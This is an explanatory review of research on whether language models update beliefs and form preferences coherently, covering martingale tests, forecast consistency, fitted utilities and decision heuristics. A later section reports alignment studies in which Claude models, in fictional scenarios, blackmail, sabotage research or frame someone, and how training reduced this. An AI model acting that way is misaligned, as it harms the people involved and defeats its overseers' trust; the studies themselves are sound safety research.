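$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid z_{1:n}).$$

Suppose a model gives the next toss a 0.6 probability of heads. If that toss is heads, its forecast for the following one will be 0.8, and if it is tails, 0.5. The model's present forecast for the second toss is then

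$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.68.$$

It gives the second toss a higher probability of heads than the first, although nothing distinguishes the two tosses. The forecasts are still coherent in the minimal sense that any sequence predictor's are, but someone who thought both tosses came from the same coin would not make them.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) gives a practical example. A drug company halfway through a trial of 100 patients asks a language model to generate results for the other 50, to see whether the trial is worth finishing. If the model violates the martingale property, its forecast shifts on average as it generates imaginary patients, even though it has received no new data about the drug. Falck and colleagues call this an introspective hallucination.

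Falck and colleagues gave several models, including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a list of 50 coin tosses and had them continue it many times. When the continuations were 25 tosses long, the results mostly stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reasoner, with GPT-4 the main exception. At 100 tosses, they fell outside it more often. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model they compared except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a list showing whether each patient had a symptom and a disease. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

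A small error rate could explain some of the failures on long continuations. If a model has a 1 percent chance of making an error at each toss, it will make at least one error in 22 percent of continuations of 25 tosses and 63 percent of continuations of 100. The failures would then be lapses in carrying out a sound rule, which is more consistent with the model having learned a general procedure. That would still not help the drug company much, because the errors would remain.

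More recent work applies the test to reasoning in words. *Martingale Score* (2025) compares a model's probability $b$ for a claim before it reasons with its probability afterward, and fits a line to the changes:

$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b.$$

For a Bayesian reasoner, $\beta_1$ is zero, because nobody should be able to predict from an opinion which way it will move. If opinions of 0.8 rise to 0.85 on average and opinions of 0.2 fall to 0.15, $\beta_1$ is about 0.17, and the reasoning is entrenching the model's initial opinions. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies this test to agents that revise their beliefs over repeated cycles of a task. It also corrects for random error in reported beliefs, which tends to disappear in the next report, looks like a reversal of opinion and can hide entrenchment. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) extends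 the property to data whose order does matter, by checking whether a model's forecasts drift as it reads its own earlier answers.

The review article *Everything Is Prediction* concludes that real language models only partly pass these tests, and that the order of the examples in a prompt changes their predictions. But when Tsvilodub and colleagues shuffled the first four rounds of each conversation, they found no significant change in how often either version of the taught model agreed with the Bayesian Assistant.

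### Forecasts on related questions

The martingale property as Falck and colleagues tested it concerns a single sequence. An agent also needs its answers to different questions to fit together, such as whether it will rain and whether it will stay dry. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this with ten rules. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, for example, and two wordings of the same question should get the same answer. Another rule, on expected evidence, carries the idea behind the martingale property over to questions about the world:

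$$P(A) = P(A \mid B)\,P(B) + P(A \mid \text{not } B)\,(1 - P(B)).$$

They score each violation by the profit that an arbitrageur, a trader who exploits inconsistent prices, could guarantee. The model's probabilities are the opening prices. A trader who moves an event's price from $q$ to $p$ receives $\ln(p/q)$ dollars if the event happens and $\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$ if it does not. If the model gives both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6, the trader moves both prices to 0.5. Whatever the weather, one trade loses 18.2 cents and the other gains 22.3 cents, for a profit of 4.1 cents.

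This score gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its opposite are worth 1 cent to the trader. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 are worth 5.7 cents, although their sum also differs from 1 by 0.1.

Paleka and colleagues counted a profit of 1 cent or more as a failure. On questions from prediction markets, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58 percent of the checks on opposites, 56 percent of those on rewording and 47 percent of those on expected evidence. These rates are a poor guide to current models, but they show that training a model to reason did not by itself make its forecasts consistent.

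The attempt to repair such errors is more informative about transfer. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o mini forecast a question and its opposite, then replaced both forecasts with the consistent pair that the arbitrageur would choose. This made the system more consistent about opposites, and repeating the process helped further. It did not reliably improve performance on other checks or make the forecasts more accurate. The lack of improvement in accuracy is unsurprising, since a forecaster that answers 50 percent to everything passes all three checks just mentioned. The researchers suggest training models on consistency scores but warn that a model could learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting any better. Their repair changed the model's outputs but not its weights, so training might generalize better.

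### How new the new tasks are

Bayesian teaching generalized, but mostly to tasks similar to the flight task. In every test, a person with stable preferences chose from a short list, and the model saw the choice and tried to predict the next one. The hotel task amounts to the same problem with different labels. The shopping task differs more, because the model has to work out a product's qualities from a description, but the pattern of evidence is the same. The models may have learned a procedure for inferring preferences from choices, which is much narrower than Bayesian updating.

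A broader test would use other kinds of evidence, such as symptoms of a machine fault or testimony from an unreliable witness. It could also include facts that change over time. A model can correctly ignore the order of the evidence if a traveler's preferences are fixed, but not if the traveler had a baby last month and no longer wants the cheap flight with two stops.

Older models had trouble with some of these kinds of evidence. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 school mathematics problems with false reasoning attached. Its average confidence rose from 74 to 93 percent, while its accuracy fell from 8 to 2 percent. On science questions, adding irrelevant text lowered its confidence from 85 to 71 percent. The flight conversations never required a model to judge whether evidence was relevant, and the simulated users never made mistakes in training, so there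 is no particular reason to expect Bayesian teaching to correct such errors.

One result does suggest broader transfer. When simulated users chose at random 10 to 60 percent of the time, the Bayesian-taught Gemma did better than the Bayesian Assistant itself. The assistant assumes that users never choose by mistake, so a single slip can make it permanently rule out the user's true preferences. The network had learned a looser version of the rule that tolerates mistakes. This version generalized better than the exact rule, as happened with the regression networks that extrapolated because they could not represent the exact mixture.

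### Where the hypotheses come from

The assistant's weakness with careless users is an instance of a general problem. Bayes' rule divides probability among hypotheses that someone has to supply. Suppose three flights differ only in price, and a traveler picks the middle one because they distrust the cheapest and can't afford the most expensive. None of the 624 simulated users prefers mid-priced flights, so only the 124 who don't care about price could have made that choice. The assistant performs every step of the update correctly, yet becomes certain that price is irrelevant to a traveler who is paying close attention to it.

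Wu (2026) develops this point philosophically in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, which draws on David Hume to examine how people come to understand causation. Wu starts from the general claim that updating redistributes probability over hypotheses the learner already understands, and does not explain how the learner came to have them. In one example, taken from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight and revises the probabilities that it is green, blue or violet. A rule can specify how those revisions should affect the person's other opinions, but it cannot explain how the person acquired the idea of violet.

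How a learner divides up the possibilities also affects the probabilities it assigns. Hume described a die with one mark on four faces and another on the other two. Someone who treats the six faces as equally likely gives the first mark a probability of two thirds, while someone who treats the two marks as equally likely gives it one half, and both can then update without error.

One reply is that hypotheses can be learned too. Wu accepts that some Bayesian models learn their priors from experience with related problems, and that others build new concepts out of simpler ones. But those models start with a set of features or a language for building concepts, which leaves the question of where these come from. A universal prior over all programs starts with a language that can express any computable pattern, but no real network can search all the programs.

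In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models records of past cases and asked for the probability of an outcome in a new one. When the cases had at most one feature, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no serious errors, as long as they could reason first. With five features, their probabilities contained errors. The instructions did not mention that the true probability depended only on how many features were present. The measured loss fell when the researchers scored the answers against a rule that used the same records but considered which features were present. Some of the apparent failure to update may therefore have been sound updating on a different hypothesis about how the data arose.

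Language models have a large advantage over the Bayesian Assistant here, because pretraining has given them a vast stock of ideas about what people want and how things work. Nobody wrote a list of possible tastes in beds or running shoes for the shopping test, yet the models improved on it, presumably because teaching strengthened their updating and pretraining supplied the hypotheses. If so, the procedure works only about as widely as pretraining supplies suitable hypotheses. Beyond that, an agent has to invent a hypothesis after the evidence arrives, as GPT-6 Astra did when it worked out the rules of unfamiliar games. Bayes' rule can compare the new hypothesis with the existing ones only after the agent has decided how much probability to move from them to the new one.

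## Whether a learned procedure makes choices coherent

An agent can update its beliefs perfectly and still choose incoherently, because choices depend on preferences as well as probabilities. Suppose a doctor knows that 90 of every 100 patients survive an operation, but recommends it when the paperwork gives the survival rate and advises against it when the paperwork gives the death rate. The doctor's beliefs are the same in both cases, so more evidence about the operation would not make the recommendations consistent.

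The kinds of training described so far do not solve this problem. The flight assistants learned to infer what a traveler wanted, but the traveler supplied the preferences. Rewards for correct answers work only where a correct answer exists, and whether to prefer a kayak to a concert ticket has no correct answer. A coherent agent needs preferences that stay the same when only the wording changes, when other options are added or removed, and as time passes.

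### Tests for coherent preferences

Decision theorists write $x \succ y$ when an agent prefers $x$ to $y$. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if $x \succ y$ and $y \succ z$ imply $x \succ z$, a condition that the job candidate in the money pump violated. If an agent's preferences over a finite list of outcomes are complete and transitive, we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number.

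Independence concerns gambles. If an agent prefers $x$ to $y$, mixing both with the same third outcome $z$ should not reverse the preference. For any probability $p$ above zero,

$$x \succ y \;\Rightarrow\; p\,x + (1-p)\,z \;\succ\; p\,y + (1-p)\,z.$$

Many people violate expected utility theory. They prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, but they also prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. The second choice is the same as the first, with each chance of winning divided by four. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference means that $U(3000) > 0.8\,U(4000)$ and the second means the opposite. Psychologists call this pattern the certainty effect, and people can show it even when they know the exact odds.

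The revealed-preference test uses purchases instead of stated opinions. Suppose apples cost $1 and oranges $2, and a shopper spends $10 on two apples and four oranges. The next day the prices swap, and the shopper spends $10 on four apples and two oranges. On each day the other day's basket would have cost only $8. The shopper therefore preferred the first basket on one day and the second on the next, and no fixed utility function that rises with quantity fits both choices. Longer records can contain contradictions that run through more than two baskets, which Hal Varian's method detects.

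Passing the test is weak evidence of coherent choice if the record is short. A shopper who split the $10 at random each day would pass this two-day version eight times out of nine.

### Fitting utilities to language models

The most extensive measurements on language models come from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Center for AI Safety. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 percent. They made 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time, labeled A and B, usually asking each question ten times and presenting each pair in both orders.

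Because the answers varied, the researchers fitted a statistical model in which an outcome's utility has an average $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability using the standard bell curve. For averages of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, the probability is 84 percent. If these utilities also predict choices that the researchers left out of the fitting, the model's preferences are close to a single ranking.

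Larger models fitted this description better. They chose more decisively, and the fitted utilities predicted more of their held-out choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sets of three outcomes had cyclic preferences, compared with the 25 percent that coin tosses would produce. These models could still be exploited, because a single cycle is enough for a money pump. The 500 outcomes make about 20.7 million sets of three, so even a rate of 0.1 percent would mean about 20,700 cycles. Most of those cycles probably involve outcomes that the model values almost equally, in which case it would pay little for each trade.

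Mazeika and colleagues also compared the utility of a gamble with the average utility of its possible results. The difference shrank with scale, both when the question stated the odds and when the model had to estimate them, as with a future election. Independence would hold if the two matched exactly, but a small average difference can hide the certainty effect. An agent that assigns a utility of 1 to $4,000 and 0.78 to $3,000 needs to overvalue certainty by only 0.03 to make both conflicting choices above.

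In another test, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. That is far better than guessing from a long list, but a model that maximized a stable utility function would name that option nearly every time.

These experiments rely on models' statements about imaginary outcomes. According to Mazeika and colleagues, earlier revealed-preference studies also found rational behavior in language models, but only in narrow tasks such as a few budget decisions. The new tests cover far more outcomes, but they involve no prices and the model has nothing to lose.

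### Wording and order

A sceptic could say that averaging created some of this coherence. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B" when it had no firm preference. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split, but an agent that has to act receives the options in only one order.

Mazeika and colleagues reply that a model answers this way to express indifference when the format does not allow it to say so. GPT-4o chose the money in both orders when the amount rose to $10,000 and the car in both orders when it fell to $1,000. Across many models, utilities also predicted held-out choices better when the researchers averaged over both orders. Order effects were rarer in larger models, although the best models of the time still had them.

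The reply explains the $3,000 case well, but indifference is a stricter condition than the reply implies. An agent that is indifferent between a car and $3,000 should prefer $3,100 to the car. The example leaves much of the range between $1,000 and $10,000 untested. Suppose GPT-4o also answered "A" at $3,500. A trader could get it to swap $3,500 for the car by listing the car first, then swap the car for $3,000 by listing the money first, leaving it $500 poorer. The model would then have a gap in its preferences, which violates completeness. An agent could protect itself by remembering what it had already turned down, but a model answering separate prompts has no such memory.

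To check the effect of wording, the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the questions and changed the labels on the options. They also placed the questions inside long records of software work. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across these versions. However, the researchers ran the checks only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and strongly correlated utilities can still rank many pairs in opposite orders. Two sets of utilities that follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.95 disagree on about one pair in ten.

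Changes to the question that go beyond style can matter much more. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, yet Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny this preference if asked directly. When they had a model answer as various politicians, the utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. The same network can therefore follow very different utility functions depending on the prompt.

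Changing a name can be enough to alter a model's behavior. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4, given an opportunity to sabotage research in a fictional scenario, misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Even if each name is treated as a separate character with its own coherent preferences, whoever writes the prompt can decide which preferences the system acts on, and two prompts could make it trade against itself.

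### Stability over time

Mazeika and colleagues also offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum after one to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which an amount $A$ after a delay of $D$ months is worth

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}.$$

An exponential curve, which reduces value by the same percentage every month, fitted badly. Across the models tested, the hyperbolic curve fitted better as capability increased.

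The researchers see this as a sign that larger models give considerable weight to the distant future, but it is also a concern for coherence. With $k = 0.25$, an agent values $1,500 in three months at $857 and so prefers $1,000 now. If both payments are delayed by a year, it values the $1,500 at $316 and the $1,000 at $250, so it prefers the $1,500. It would pay a small fee to swap the earlier payment for the later one, then pay another a year later to swap back. Larger models' preferences may therefore become more coherent across pairs of outcomes but remain inconsistent over time.

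A hyperbolic curve can also come from sound reasoning about risk. Suppose an agent does not know how likely a promised payment is to fall through each month. If its uncertainty about that monthly risk follows an exponential distribution with an average of $k$, the chance of still receiving the money after $D$ months is exactly $1/(1+kD)$. When a year passes without the payment falling through, the agent uses Bayes' rule to lower its estimate of the risk. It then values the $1,500 at $1,263 and keeps to its plan. Both agents would give the same answers in Mazeika and colleagues' experiment, since every question offered an immediate payment. Telling them apart would require asking about the same two dates again after time had passed.

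### Teaching preferences and strategy

Training can give a model new preferences, but it is harder to show that the model has learned a procedure for ranking outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues used a language model to simulate an assembly of American citizens, then trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the assembly's choices. The trained model's agreement with the assembly's majority on held-out comparisons rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent.

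The researchers regard this as substantial generalization. However, the 10,196 training comparisons and the 2,550 test comparisons used the same 373 outcomes, so the test covered new pairings more than new outcomes. Each outcome appeared in about 55 training comparisons on average, and a model could do well by storing one score per outcome. The training clearly changed the model's preferences, but the share of open questions that it answered with its highest-utility option fell slightly, from 36.6 to 30.0 percent.

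In *Reasoning Like an Economist*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to teach a model a way of making decisions. They collected 2,100 problems from 15 areas of economic reasoning, including game theory and common biases, and kept 300 for testing. They first trained a model with seven billion parameters to imitate 868 worked solutions from a larger model, then used reinforcement learning to train it on the training problems.

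The researchers then had the model play two sets of games. In one, it played against a copy of itself, and the researchers measured how often the two reached a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing only its own move. In the other, it played against GPT-4o mini.

| Test | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out problems solved, out of 300 | 145 | 179 | 186 |
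| Equilibrium play, simultaneous moves | 39% | 47% | 51% |
| Equilibrium play, moves in turn | 79% | 78% | 86% |
| Wins against GPT-4o mini | 49% | 53% | 56% |

The training included no games against another player, so some of what the model learned about strategy apparently carried over to them. The share of equilibrium play rose from 25 to 65 percent in one game of moving or waiting, but fell from 65 to 50 percent in another game. Each result against GPT-4o mini comes from only 100 games, ten of each kind, so chance could easily explain the difference between 49 and 56 percent. The model lost every game of Nim before and after training. Zhou and colleagues point out that Nim has a winning formula that is unrelated to incentives and that their training problems did not cover.

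These tests measure skill at pursuing goals that the game supplies. The rules fix the value of each result, so a player with no stable preferences of its own can still find the best reply. The training problems included 75 on the certainty effect, but success in the games would not show that the model avoids it. Equilibrium play also differs from good play in the ordinary sense. In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, though both would do better if they cooperated. The trained model reached that equilibrium in all 20 trials.

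### Principles and conduct

Training for good conduct gives a clearer comparison of practising answers and learning principles. Kutasov and colleagues used fictional scenarios in which a Claude model could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Before extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the test, in which the assistant always behaved well. Misconduct on the test fell only to 15 percent. When the assistant in the training examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with more examples it reached about 1 percent. But this training did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, so the test was no longer a good indicator of how the model would behave elsewhere.

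In another set of examples, the user rather than the model faced an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gave careful advice based on Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document that sets out how Claude should act and why. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice improved the model's own behavior on the original test as much as about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios had. The model trained on the advice also had the best overall score for misbehavior in the audits.

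Switching from temptation to advice was not enough to produce this result. In the last step of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of the constitution more closely. Without that step, misconduct was 19 percent, almost as high as before training. The quality of the reasoning in the examples evidently mattered a lot, which supports the researchers' view that models should learn why an action is right. The researchers had also tried many datasets before choosing this one, so the result shows what carefully designed training can do and may not be typical.

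Other results from 2026 confirm that such transfer is hard to predict. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in long simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, whether the training documents portrayed AI behaving well or badly made little difference in realistic tests of chat and agent behavior. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent by training on documents about the constitution and stories of admirable AIs, and found that improvements of this kind survived later reinforcement learning.

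In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. His view is compatible with the success of the advice data, which stood out because the more obvious approach had failed to transfer.

All these studies measure conduct, not coherence in the technical sense. An agent that always seeks reward, or commits blackmail whenever it helps, could have transitive preferences, while a model that never harms anyone might have cyclic preferences among kayaks, parrots and concert tickets. Conduct is evidence about coherence when a model behaves well under one description of a situation and badly under another, because its choice then depends on the wording. The advice data may have made Claude more consistent in this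 respect, but a lower rate of misconduct could also come from a general reluctance to act.

### Simple rules under a complexity limit

Real agents have limited resources, so the best rule for them may ignore much of what they know. In *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022) used meta-learning to find which rules training produces when resources are limited. Their recurrent network judged which of two options was better, using four numerical features, and received the correct answer after each choice. Each task had ten rounds and its own hidden weights for the features.

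Training minimized the sum of two terms:

$$\text{average prediction loss} \;+\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\Theta)\,\|\,p(\Theta)\big).$$

The second term measures how many bits it takes to store the procedure. Here $\Theta$ stands for the network's weights, $q$ is the distribution over them that training produces, and $p$ is a prior that favors weights of zero. A larger $\beta$ forces the network to use a simpler procedure by limiting storage, but it doesn't limit the time available for each decision.

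With this limit, the best procedure depended on what was known about the tasks. If the features always appeared in order of importance, the network relied on the first one alone. If a higher value was always better but the order was unknown, it gave all four equal weight. Without either kind of information, it learned separate weights. When Binz and colleagues removed the limit, the network tended to use the simple rules only in the early rounds of a task and then combined several features.

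People behaved similarly in three experiments. In the first, 28 students predicted the winners of an alien sports competition from four attributes listed in order of importance. They were right 68 percent of the time, about as often as someone using only the top attribute would have been.

Such rules can work very well in the right environment. Suppose each feature is either present or absent, and the features are worth 8, 4, 2 and 1 points. Since 8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1, and 4 is more than 2 + 1, the better of two options is always the one that has the first feature on which they differ. If the features are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points instead, the same rule wrongly picks an option with only the first feature, worth 4 points, over an option with the other three, worth 6. Simple rules also do well when there are few examples, because a learner with little data tends to misjudge the weight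 of each feature.

An agent can choose badly and still choose coherently. Both of the network's simple rules give each option a single number, either its first feature or the sum of all four. Ranking options by one number cannot produce a cycle, so an agent that applies either rule consistently will make transitive choices even in an environment where the rule works badly.

A rule that includes a threshold can make choices incoherent. Binz and colleagues considered a rule that ignores a feature when the options are nearly equal on it, but found that it did not explain people's choices better. The job candidate in the money pump may be using such a rule: take the better-paid post if the salaries differ by more than $600, and otherwise take the more prestigious one. At a university where all salaries are within $600 of each other, the candidate always takes the more prestigious post and never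 cycles. With the three contracts at $5,000, $5,500 and $6,000, the same rule produces a cycle. Training at the first university could not distinguish this rule from a preference for prestige, because the two agree on every choice there.

Switching between rules can also make choices incoherent. Suppose one apartment scores 9, 2, 2 and 2 on four features and another scores 7, 6, 6 and 6. Someone who looks only at the first feature takes the first apartment, and someone who adds up the scores takes the second. An agent can reasonably use different rules when it has different information. But if it has the same information and the layout of a web page determines which rule it uses, whoever designs the page can reverse its choice.

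Designers can prevent preference cycles by making a system score each option separately and choose the one with the highest score. This also keeps the other options on the menu from affecting how any two are ranked. But a system that scores descriptions can still give the same outcome two different scores, as when a doctor describes it as a 90 percent survival rate or a 10 percent death rate.
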